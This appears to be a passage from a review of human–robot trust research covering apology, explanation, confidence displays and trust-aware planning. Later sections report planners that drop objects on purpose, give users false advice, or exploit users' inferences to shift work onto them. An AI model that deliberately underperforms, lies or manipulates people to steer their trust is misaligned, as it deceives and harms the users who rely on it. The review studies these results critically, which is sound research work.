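A repair can therefore restore trust while making calibration worse. The long explanation worked best on people with low trust, who were right to be wary under the study's scoring. It also gave them little reason to expect better results, because each trial introduced a robot with a new name. Cleaning the last robot's camera did not make the next robot more reliable, and the success rate stayed at 0.75 throughout. For a robot that succeeded 95% of the time, the same message would have moved people towards the better choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial when the robot is at fault, an ethical question for a later section.

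### Acknowledging a failure

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, compared trying to repair trust after a robot's failure with saying nothing. Fifty-four people each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place shapes on a printed outline. The researchers programmed failures into the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. The robot froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it had.

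Each participant saw the robot fail three times during the session and respond differently each time. After one failure, it said nothing. After another, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong, and asked the person to fix it if necessary. After the remaining failure, it named the fault and apologised, and it corrected the error if it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure and did not change significantly between the second and third. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it stayed silent. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague acknowledgement and the specific one with a correction. Acknowledging a freeze brought no benefit. Some participants had mistaken the pause for ordinary processing time, so the acknowledgement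 may have alerted them to a fault they would have overlooked.

Participants' comments suggest why silence did harm. Several did not know whether to step in, and one began to think they had misread the puzzle. By acknowledging a failure, a robot lets the user know that its work needs checking, which is useful even if the robot is no more reliable afterwards. The experiment cannot isolate this benefit, because both kinds of acknowledgement included an apology and one often came with a correction as well.

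Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether people mind different failures more than the same one repeated. Eighteen participants saw one type of failure three times, and 36 saw all three types. People rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure was of a new type, but trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The repeated-failure group had only six people for each type of failure, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. A repeated fault might seem easier to tolerate, since a user who knows that a robot often fails to grip small pieces can place those pieces and leave the rest to the robot.

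### When the robot apologises or explains

A robot's apology may work better when people are next deciding whether to rely on it, since by then they may have forgotten or discounted an earlier one. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, compared early and late repair in a simulated office evacuation. After making a mistake, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave people further reasons to trust it, either straight away or later, when it was asking them to follow it in the emergency. The later repair worked better.

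Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, also found that trust repair was more effective when delayed. They add that attention seemed to strongly influence whether people followed the robot, so an early message may have failed partly because people were not thinking about it when they had to choose. If so, a delayed apology works better because it reaches people as they decide, even though it gives them no new evidence that the robot knows the way out.

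An explanation during the incident can also help, though the benefit may take time to appear. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game in which some fires required help from a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

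| Average trust, 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust dropped by a similar amount in both groups at first, but by the end it was significantly higher among players who had received the explanation. The robot went back to fighting fires after the refusal, and trust partly recovered even among players told only that it was busy. The explanation probably worked together with this later help, because once the robot was back, players who knew why it had been away had less reason to suspect that it would abandon them.

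The evidence for lasting repair is weaker than these ratings suggest. Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points without an explanation and by 5.79 with one. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first drop was statistically significant. But the two drops are nearly equal, so this is poor evidence that the explanation affected these scores. The comparison may also partly reflect politeness, since "I'm busy" is a curt reply to a teammate facing a fire.

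A refusal also raises different doubts from an error, because the robot could have helped and did not. Kox (2025) found that explaining an error repaired all the dimensions of trustworthiness studied, whereas explaining a deliberate choice repaired only perceived ability. In the firefighting game, however, ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork rose after the explanation. But that robot had an unusually good reason, and one that refused in order to save its battery might have been rated lower.

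### Repeated failures and broken promises

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises on 240 people who saw a robot make three mistakes. None fully restored trust. Webb and colleagues object that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover, which would limit the finding to failures close together. In The Good Men Project's *Robots can't fully regain human trust after 3 mistakes*, Esterwood recommends making sure a robot has mastered a task before it tries to repair trust.

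Promises are especially risky for a robot that may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise raised trust more than a simple explanation did. They also cite *Robot Broken Promise*, in which Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied repeated failures online. When the robot had promised to improve and then failed again, trust fell more sharply than when it had not responded to the first failure.

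A robot's broken promise can damage trust more than silence in two ways. First, the promise raises expectations. Suppose a user expects 60% success after the first failure, and a promise raises this to 80%. If a second failure lowers the estimate to 50% whether or not the robot made the promise, trust falls by 30 points with the promise and 10 without it, but ends at the same level. Second, the broken promise gives the user reason to doubt what the robot says. If the user stops believing its reports that a delivery has arrived or a door is locked, trust may end up lower than it would have after silence.

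The less reliable a robot is, the sooner it is likely to break a promise not to repeat a mistake. In the hospital simulation, the apology included an assurance that the mistake would not happen again. A single robot with a success rate of 0.75 that made this promise and kept working would have a 58% chance of failing at least once in its next three deliveries (1 − 0.75³). At a success rate of 0.99, the chance would be about 3%, low enough to make the promise reasonable.

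Compensation may work better when a robot fails repeatedly. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust and then tried to repair it. Compensation was the most effective response. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort.

Unlike an apology, compensation can also make relying on the robot a better choice. If the deployer in the hospital simulation refunded 75 of the 100 points lost after each failure, *L* would fall to 25 and the threshold to 55/75, or about 0.73. Delegating to the 75% robot would then earn 31.25 points on average, slightly more than manual control, although the robot would fail just as often. A refund can make up for lost points and perhaps for a broken cup, but a patient who misses an urgent dose still needs the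 medicine, so a robot helps more by promptly reporting the missed delivery than by promising never to miss another.

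## Showing a robot's limits to correct too much or too little trust

A robot can help the user after a failure by promptly reporting it, as with a missed delivery. It can also show its limits beforehand, so that people take over the tasks it does badly and leave it the ones it does well. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) call lowering trust that is too high "dampening" and raising trust that is too low "repair".

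Making people warier of a robot in general is a poor substitute for showing them its limits. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes an online experiment in which people looked for potholes in road images from a simulated drone, either checking each image by eye or leaving it to the drone's automatic inspection. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, while people checking by eye were right about 81% and 86% of the time. If half the checks take place in each kind of weather, someone who always relies on the drone gets 70% right, someone who never does gets about 84%, and someone who relies on it only in good weather gets 88%.

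### Reliability figures and confidence displays

The most direct way to show a robot's limits is to tell users how often it succeeds, but an overall success rate doesn't show which tasks or conditions cause failures. A confidence display can change with the situation. If the display is accurate, the robot succeeds at about 80% of the tasks for which it shows 80% confidence. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking confidence estimates against observed accuracy. Small changes in a display may have little effect, since *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability.

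Even a large, accurate change in a robot's displayed reliability can fail to affect what people do. In the drone experiment, an on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability of the automatic inspection. When good weather gave way to a thunderstorm, visibility dropped and the indicator fell. The analysis covers the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The 28 people who had only the indicator to guide them checked 15% of images by eye in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. They mostly kept relying on the drone, although the researchers had told them that people checking by eye get about 75% right.

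Okamura and Yamada suggest that these participants noticed the indicator without working out what it meant for their choice. Time pressure may also have contributed. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 target checkpoints by eye would take about 550 seconds, but the limit was 510. Participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct, so they had little chance to discover that the indicator was accurate.

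### Explanations of what a robot knows

Unlike a percentage, an explanation can give the evidence behind a robot's choice. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared automatically generated explanations. Their robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which assigns probabilities to things the robot can't observe directly and selects the action with the best expected result. Software turned this reasoning into sentences by filling in templates. In a related paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, they argue that existing explanation algorithms did not convey a robot's quantitative reasoning well enough.

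Suppose a search robot reports that a building is probably safe because its chemical sensor found nothing. A user who knows that the sensor often misses gas can discount this report and still trust the robot's map. The explanation is less useful if the robot treats a faulty sensor as reliable, because it will then give a clear and confident reason for a bad decision.

de Visser and colleagues report that automatically generated explanations improved transparency, trust and team performance, especially when the robot had low capabilities. The better performance is the more encouraging result. Higher trust in a poor robot may simply be overtrust, but a team that performs better has probably learned something about when to follow the robot.

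Sometimes a robot should explain why it isn't starting a task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) presents tests of whether robot agents recognise requests they can't carry out. In one example, someone asks for the warm cup, and a good response is that the robot can't tell from the image alone which cup is warm. The user can then infer that the robot lacks a temperature reading, not that it is bad at fetching cups. If the robot picks a cup at random instead, the user learns nothing about this limit.

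### Movements that show a failed attempt

A robot can also show a physical limit by moving. When a robot arm can't lift a heavy cup, it may stop with its hand on the cup, which could look like a software crash. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a way to make the robot visibly attempt the task instead. The hand stays where it got stuck, while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the hand would have made. For example, the robot keeps hold of the heavy cup and repeatedly raises its elbow.

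The software searches for a smooth movement that avoids collisions and resembles the intended one. Let **v** be the movement of a body part, **w** the movement the hand should have made, and θ the angle between them. Each body part then scores

|**v**| |**w**| (cos θ)^*k*.

Large movements in the right direction score highest. If *k* is 1, a movement 60 degrees off the right direction scores half as much as an equally large movement in that direction. With *k* at 1, the robot twisted its elbow too much when it tried to lift the cup. Kwon and colleagues used *k* = 3 in their experiments, so the 60-degree movement scored only an eighth as much.

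In an experiment, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the generated attempt, and the others saw the robot repeat the action that had failed. Of those who saw the generated attempt, 95% identified the robot's goal from four options, compared with 60% of those who saw the repetition. They also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five possible causes, about second on average instead of third.

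Participants then watched the other version and compared the two. They rated the robot that made visible attempts as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, although both versions failed at the task. The extra trust may be justified if the robot is easier to help. But the researchers did not ask people to decide which later tasks to give the robot, so it is unclear whether the extra trust would lead to better decisions. The method also covers only tasks in which the hand can't move to its target, not failures to grip or see an object.

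### Previewing decisions that matter

Users can also inspect a robot's decisions before relying on it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people critical states, which are situations where the choice of action makes a large difference. The software finds them using the robot's own estimates. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the long-run result the robot expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The situation is critical if

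max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where the designer sets the threshold *t*. On an empty road, three possible actions might be worth 10, 9 and 9, so the best is only 0.67 above the average. If the car ahead brakes hard, braking might be worth 10 and the two alternatives −50 each, which puts the best action 40 above the average.

A user who sees the robot choose badly in a critical state can refuse to use it or plan to take over in that state. The user should also worry if the set of critical states omits an obviously dangerous situation, because the robot may not have learned the danger. For example, a self-driving car might treat a pedestrian on a crosswalk as critical but not one crossing elsewhere.

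People noticed a program's wrong actions more easily than they noticed that an important situation was missing from the examples they saw. Huang and colleagues had 72 people judge a program that played the video game Pong. Some saw it act correctly in its critical states. Others saw it take a wrong action, or saw a set of critical states that left out an important one or included a needless one. A comparison group learned only that the program won 95% of the time. Seeing a wrong action significantly lowered trust, but a missing state did not. Even after watching the program act correctly, almost half the participants chose to take over in a similar situation, so the examples left some people with too little trust.

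In a further experiment, 60 people judged two programs that drove a simulated car. Their crash rates were similar, at once every 700 time steps for the better program and once every 640 for the worse one, but the worse program failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Participants saw each program's critical states, its behaviour in random states, or a minute of its driving. Only those who saw the critical states took control from the worse program significantly more often than from the better one. They also gave the better program higher trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

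People who saw critical states took control of both programs less often than the other participants. Intervening less is useful when a program can handle the situation, but it may have led some people to leave the worse program in charge when it was likely to crash.

### Modest introductions and first sessions

Dampening trust may be especially useful when people first meet a robot, because they often expect too much of machines. de Visser and colleagues suggest that a robot could list tasks it cannot do, warn that it may perform poorly in the current circumstances, or ask for help. They also suggest showing users its record and what a failure looks like. The paper does not test these proposals.

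A modest description is most useful when it is specific. If a robot says "I sometimes make mistakes", the user has no reason to treat one task differently from another. If it says "I often drop wet glasses", the user can trust it less with wet glasses and still rely on it for dry cups.

Even a specific warning may not be enough. Before the drone flight, the researchers told participants that the automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with weather and sunshine. Participants' first experience was in good weather, and those with only the indicator still did not switch when the storm began. A better first session might include a stormy checkpoint and reveal the correct answer, so that people connect the weather and the lower indicator with errors.

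In such a session for a home robot, the user could watch the robot carry a dry cup and then drop a wet plastic glass, and could practise stopping it. The trainer should also say how often the robot succeeds at each task. Otherwise, a user who sees one success and one failure might conclude that it fails half the time. Staging a failure to show a real limit differs from making a robot fail on purpose at a task it can do, though both can lower trust.

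### Cues that depend on the user's trust

Constant displays can add to people's workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes. Adaptive calibration avoids some of this by giving a cue only when the user seems to trust the system too much or too little. The system estimates the user's trust, *H*, from behaviour such as how often the person accepts its work. It also estimates its own reliability, *M*, and takes the signed difference

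Δ = *H* − *M*.

If Δ is above a threshold τ, the user appears to overtrust the system and receives a warning. If Δ is below −τ, the user appears to undertrust it and receives encouragement. The user's next choice updates the estimate of trust, and the loop repeats.

Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment used an early version of their method, which identified overtrust from people's choices instead of calculating a numerical gap. The researchers assumed that people who chose automatic inspection trusted the drone more than their own eyes. They counted this choice as overtrust if people were more accurate than the drone in the current weather. A cue appeared when someone overtrusted the drone at a checkpoint and had already done so at either of the previous two.

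The researchers compared four cues. Every group, including the one without a cue, also had the reliability indicator.

| Cue | Checked by eye, good weather | Checked by eye, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

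The written message was "This choice might not be a good idea." In the storm, it was the only cue that led people to check images by eye significantly more often than people who got no cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.18), but people who saw the message scored significantly higher on a measure of how well they told images with potholes from images without them. The gain in accuracy was also about what the extra checking should produce, since checking 63% of images at 86% accuracy and leaving 37% to the drone at 50% gives about 73% correct. The message therefore probably helped, but the groups may have been too small to confirm it.

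The message criticised participants' choice of automatic inspection right after they made it, so some may have followed it as advice without changing their view of the drone's reliability.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a newer version that calculates the signed gap, but they tested it on a chatbot, not a robot. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks over 144 recorded steps. The system estimated their trust mainly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers, and partly from ratings. A hidden researcher supplied the evidence about the chatbot's reliability, inserted some faults and chose when to intervene. The system was therefore only partly automatic, and the study can't establish what caused changes in trust.

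In one legal session, the participant's estimated trust was 0.876 when an inserted fault lowered the chatbot's estimated reliability to 0.492. The gap of 0.384 was far above the threshold of 0.06, so the system recorded overtrust. After the participant saw and rated the answer, estimated trust fell to 0.650. Some of the apparent overtrust therefore arose only because the system recorded the fault before the participant could react to it.

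A poor estimate of reliability can also make the loop move trust in the wrong direction. Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's initial reliability at 0.925, its underlying model's score on a general test of knowledge. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in apparent undertrust. The system's message for undertrust was that the chatbot performed well in general and users could rely on it. If the chatbot was worse at the legal task than on the general test, this message would have encouraged overtrust.

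When people appeared to overtrust the chatbot, correcting its answer narrowed the gap between their estimated trust and *M*, the system's estimate of the chatbot's reliability, in all six cases. Additional explanation did so in only one of four. But the system counted a correction as evidence of reliability, so *M* rose by design. Estimated trust also rose in three of the six cases. The corrections brought the chatbot closer to what people expected of it. That may be more useful than lowering their expectations, but it isn't evidence that people had become more careful.

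The two systems can also differ on whether a person needs a warning. Suppose a user expects a robot to succeed 70% of the time, its true rate is 60%, and the user succeeds only 50% of the time. The CRiDiT rule detects overtrust because the user's expectation is 10 percentage points too high. Okamura and Yamada's rule does not, because relying on the robot is still the better choice. A warning could lead this user to take over a task the robot does better. It could still be useful if the user also supervises the robot, because someone who expects too few failures may watch it too little.

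### Trust over a long relationship

de Visser and colleagues extend calibration from single tasks to months or years of working together. Borrowing from research on couples, they propose that a person and a robot build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows with positive acts and shrinks with negative ones. A team with plenty of goodwill can work informally. With little goodwill, it may need explicit rules, such as requiring the robot to ask permission before starting its next task.

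In de Visser and colleagues' theory, the robot tries to predict when it will fall short of the user's expectations. If it predicts a failure, it lowers expectations in advance and can refer back to its warning afterwards. If it fails unexpectedly, it tries to repair trust. If it warns of a failure that doesn't happen, it has made itself seem less capable than it is, and repeated false alarms may reduce trust over time. The researchers also recommend dampening trust after a lucky success or an unnoticed error, since the user might otherwise overestimate the robot.

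The theory predicts that a large store of goodwill will absorb occasional failures. This is reasonable if a reliable robot makes a rare mistake, but goodwill could also keep trust high when a worn gripper has made the robot less reliable. The theory also predicts that calibrated trust will build goodwill, but it does not explain how to stop goodwill from distorting calibration. Testing this would require following teams for months and comparing people's expectations with the robot's changing performance.

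### Ignored warnings and disuse

There is some evidence for the concerns that people will ignore a robot's warnings or stop using it. When people appeared to overtrust the chatbot and received only its standard reminder to check the output, estimated trust did not change in 21 of 26 steps. In the Pong experiment, many people took over in situations that the program had just shown it could handle.

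Ignoring a warning is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a robot fails at 5% of its tasks, and warns before 80% of its failures but also before 10% of its successes. In 1,000 tasks, it will give 135 warnings, and only 40 of them will precede failures. The robot succeeds at about 70% of tasks after a warning and almost 99% without one. With the thresholds from the first section, a user should take over after a warning if the robot is carrying crystal glasses (0.8), but not plastic cups (0.33).

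A constant reminder that the system can make mistakes does not help people make this distinction. The written message in the drone experiment changed behaviour more, possibly because it appeared when people were relying on the drone in the wrong conditions and referred directly to their choice. Showing a robot's limits doesn't always lead to disuse. In the driving experiment, people who saw critical states took control less often than those who saw random states or a minute of driving. But in the drone analysis, the storm lasted through the final checkpoint, so it is unknown whether people who had switched to checking by eye would have relied on the drone again once the weather cleared.

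## Robots that plan with a model of the user's trust

The warnings in the drone experiment appeared only after people had relied on the drone in the wrong conditions. A robot can also plan ahead, choosing actions partly for their effect on how much the user will trust it later. To do this, its software has to predict how each event will change the user's trust and what the user will do at each level of trust.

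### Treating trust as a hidden state

The search robot that explained its sensor readings planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the same method can handle trust. A POMDP describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, the robot's action earns a reward and leads from the current state to each possible next state with a known probability. The software looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. Part of the state is hidden from the robot, so the software updates its probabilities for that part as evidence comes in.

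Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treated the user's trust as the hidden part and called the result a trust-POMDP. In their task, a person and a robot arm clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The team earns these points:

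| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the threshold rule from the first section, letting the robot take the glass is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 9/12, or 0.75. The threshold is about 0.67 for the can and zero for a bottle, since dropping a sealed bottle carries no penalty.

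The model represents trust as a number from 1 to 7 that changes after each object. To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues collected data online from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and answered Muir's four questions after every object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with the largest drops when trust had been high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or dropped slightly.

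A further rule links trust to behaviour. The more people trust the robot, the higher their estimate *b* of its chance of succeeding with the object. The probability that they let it continue is

1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *x* is the reward they expect if they do. For the glass, *x* is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), or 12*b* − 9. Someone who puts the robot's chance at 0.6 lets it continue 14% of the time. At 0.75 this rises to 50%, and at 0.9 to 86%. The rule is rough, because for a bottle *x* is never more than 1. It therefore predicts that even a person who is certain of success will step in 27% of the time.

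The planner combines these parts and searches for the policy with the highest expected team reward over the whole task. Picking up a bottle earns only 1 point, but succeeding makes the person more likely to let the robot take the glass later. The person's reaction also gives the software evidence about their trust.

### Tests of the table-clearing robot

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a planner that ignored trust and assumed that people's expectations of the robot never change. With that planner, the robot reached for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. With the trust-POMDP, it started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The robot always succeeded in these tests, so every intervention lost the team points.

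In an online experiment with 201 people, participants working with the trust-POMDP stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With a real robot arm and 20 people, the reductions were 71% and 100%. Team rewards were significantly higher in both experiments. The robot estimated trust from the model alone, without access to the questionnaire answers.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than late ones, so an early success with the glass or can made up for the extra interventions. The trust-POMDP's advantage therefore seems to come from reaching for the glass later, after people had watched it handle easier objects and were more willing to let it try.

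The evidence that trust itself explains people's choices is weaker. Chen and colleagues' trust-based rule fitted the data only slightly better than a version in which people's expectations stayed fixed, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (closer to zero is better). The trust-based rule has at least three more parameters, and a standard penalty of one point for each would cancel almost all the gain. The experiments did not include a robot that always took the bottles first without estimating trust, so the benefit may have come entirely from starting with easy objects.

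### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues then asked what the planner would do if the robot usually dropped the glass. They set its chance of failure at 0.9, so each attempt would lose 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9) and the team would do better if the person stepped in. The planner's first solution was to reach for the glass at the start, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to take over.

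The robot's behaviour changed when the researchers let it fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for carrying a bottle from 1 to 0.3. It now reached for the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, the software estimated that trust was high, and the robot dropped the bottles on purpose to lower it, so that the person was likely to step in when the robot went for the glass. If the person had already stepped in on the can, trust did not need lowering, and the robot did not fail deliberately.

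A robot that deliberately drops three bottles gives up 0.9 points, while a person who takes over the glass saves 7.8 points on average. Dropping the bottles therefore raises the expected reward if it makes the person more likely to step in by over about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have had to be about 38 percentage points, which may be why the robot deliberately dropped bottles only after the reward was cut.

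Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy earned an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant and shows that more trust can worsen results when a robot is unreliable. But Chen and colleagues tested deliberate failure only on simulated people, who behaved exactly as the planner's model predicted. Real people might switch the robot off after it drops a second bottle, or work out that it is failing on purpose.

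Deliberate failure also calibrates trust poorly. The model represents trust as a single number, so when the robot drops a bottle, the person trusts it less with the glass but also with bottles, which it carries well. The robot had few better options because it could not speak and the rules did not let it leave the glass to the person. A robot that could say "I usually drop glasses" might get the same help without dropping anything. A later section discusses whether deliberate failure is permissible.

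A planner can also influence trust by changing how much information it shows. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, modelled human trust and workload and used the model to vary how much information a decision aid gave. In experiments with people, they found that this could improve the team's performance.

### Trust as a running count

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, used a simpler model of how trust changes. It keeps a count *a* of good experiences with the robot and a count *b* of bad ones. Trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and its average is

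*a* / (*a* + *b*).

In their simulations, each success adds 10 to *a* and each failure adds 20 to *b*, because failures tend to affect trust more. Suppose a user starts at (100, 50), with trust of 0.67. One failure changes the counts to (100, 70) and lowers trust to 0.59. Three successes raise it only to 0.65, and a fourth restores it to 0.67, at (140, 70).

The number of successes needed to make up for one failure is 2*a*/*b*, so it rises with trust. A user who starts at (50, 100), with trust of 0.33, needs only one. Trust also becomes more stable with experience, so at (1000, 500) a failure lowers it by less than 0.01.

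Because failures count double, trust in this model eventually settles at *p*/(2 − *p*) for a robot that succeeds at a rate *p*, or about 0.82 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. If trust stands for the success rate the user expects, the model's users will undertrust an imperfect robot however long they work with it.

### False advice for people who do the opposite

Guo and colleagues applied the model to a simulated search of 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot goes in first and then advises a person whether to put on protective gear. The gear takes time, but a person without it will be hurt if there is a threat. With their weights for time and health, the costs are:

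| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues compared two models of how people respond to a robot's advice. In both, a person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust in the robot. When people don't follow it, in the disuse model they ignore the robot and use their own judgement, and in the reverse psychology model they do the opposite of what it recommends.

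Suppose the robot knows that a site is safe and the person's trust is 1/3. Under reverse psychology, honest advice to skip the gear leads the person to wear it two times out of three, at an average cost of about 35. False advice to wear it leads them to skip it two times out of three, at an average cost of about 21. A planner that assumes reverse psychology therefore gives false advice.

After false advice, the person finds no threat, counts the recommendation as a failure and trusts the robot less, which makes them still more likely to do the opposite next time. The planner assigns very low trust almost as much value as very high trust, because both make people predictable. It even gives false advice when trust is slightly above one half, because failures change trust faster than successes do. With the disuse model, false advice has no benefit, because it doesn't affect people who ignore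 the robot and can only mislead those who follow it.

To discourage the lying, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for advice that raises trust. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and shrank to almost nothing by the last. The planner then gave honest advice in most situations while several sites remained, but it still lied to distrustful users at the final site, where the bonus was too small to prevent this.

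The table gives the average mission reward and final trust when the robot is accurate and trust starts at 0.33.

| Planner assumes people will | What people actually do | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768, trust 0.22 | −833, trust 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Use their own judgement | −809, trust 0.22 | −763, trust 0.35 |
| Use their own judgement | Do the opposite | −878, trust 0.48 | −877, trust 0.48 |
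| Use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | −711, trust 0.48 | −713, trust 0.48 |

The bonus loses 65 points if people really do the opposite of what the robot advises, but gains 46 points if the planner has wrongly assumed that they will, because fewer people receive bad advice. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus loses almost no points.

The choice of assumption matters more than the bonus. Wrongly assuming reverse psychology gives a result 98 points below the best in the table. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology with one another, but their own study is a simulation, so it does not show that people do this with robots. A designer who builds in the assumption without evidence may produce a robot that lies for no benefit.

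In a later simulation, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, designed a trust bonus with a guaranteed limit on how much task reward the robot would give up to earn it. They gave each level of trust a score, then added to the robot's reward when trust moved to a higher-scoring level and subtracted from it when trust moved to a lower-scoring one. Apart from a discount on later rewards, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score. The robot can't change the starting score, so the planner can gain from the bonus only by ending at a higher score. If the possible final scores differ by no more than 30 points, the planner will never give up more than 30 points of task reward to earn the bonus.

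As the limit rose, the simulated robot gave honest advice at lower and lower levels of trust. Guo and colleagues note that a designer could instead reward movement towards a chosen level of trust, which would suit calibration better than always seeking more trust. They did not test this. If trust started above the target, such a reward might lead the robot to make deliberate mistakes like the dropped bottles.

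*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested the count model with 54 people in a computer simulation of a similar search, using a version of the disuse model. Advice counted as a success if following it gave the user at least as good a result as ignoring it, judged by the user's own priorities, such as saving time or avoiding injury. When the robot started with a good estimate of typical priorities, adapting to each user did not seem to raise trust. When it started without one, users trusted it more if it learned and adopted their priorities, although the team did no better on the mission. Every version of the robot used a model of trust to plan, so these experiments don't show whether such planning helps.

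### Exploiting what people infer from a robot's actions

A planner can also take advantage of how people interpret a robot's behaviour. People often assume that a robot is only trying to do its task, and they infer its aims or abilities from what it does. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) call users trusting if they make this assumption and do not suspect that the robot is acting to influence them. This kind of trust is closer to trust in the robot's sincerity than in its ability.

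In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates in a round, but they can't both bring plates at the same time. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end. The penalty for carrying *u* plates in a round is 0.2*u*² points for the robot and 0.25*u*² for the person. If the person knows the robot's penalty, the robot brings two plates in each round. The person earns 4 points, and the robot earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4.

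The robot can do better by bringing one plate in the first round and none in the second. A trusting person concludes that carrying plates must be hard for the robot and brings two in the second round. The table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot earns 2.8 points, 0.4 more than it otherwise would, while the person earns 2 points, 2 fewer than otherwise.

Suspicion protects a person only if they also know something about the robot. If they have good reason to expect that carrying plates is easy for the robot, and realise that it may be trying to influence them, seeing it bring one plate won't convince them that carrying is hard for it, so the robot brings all four. But even a perfectly rational person who starts with little idea of how hard carrying is for the robot ends up carrying two plates, because a robot for which carrying was hard would also have brought just one.

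A robot can mislead someone without leaving them worse off. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it gave the goal little weight, so the person took over. Both did better than when the robot acted as if the person already knew its aims. The trick could backfire if the simulated person did not learn from the robot's behaviour, because the robot then wasted effort pulling the table away from the goal.

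Losey and Sadigh tested a similar strategy on ten people who used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other pushed the pole off balance at the start to get people more involved. This could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. People put in more effort with the disruptive version, but the pole stayed upright for less time.

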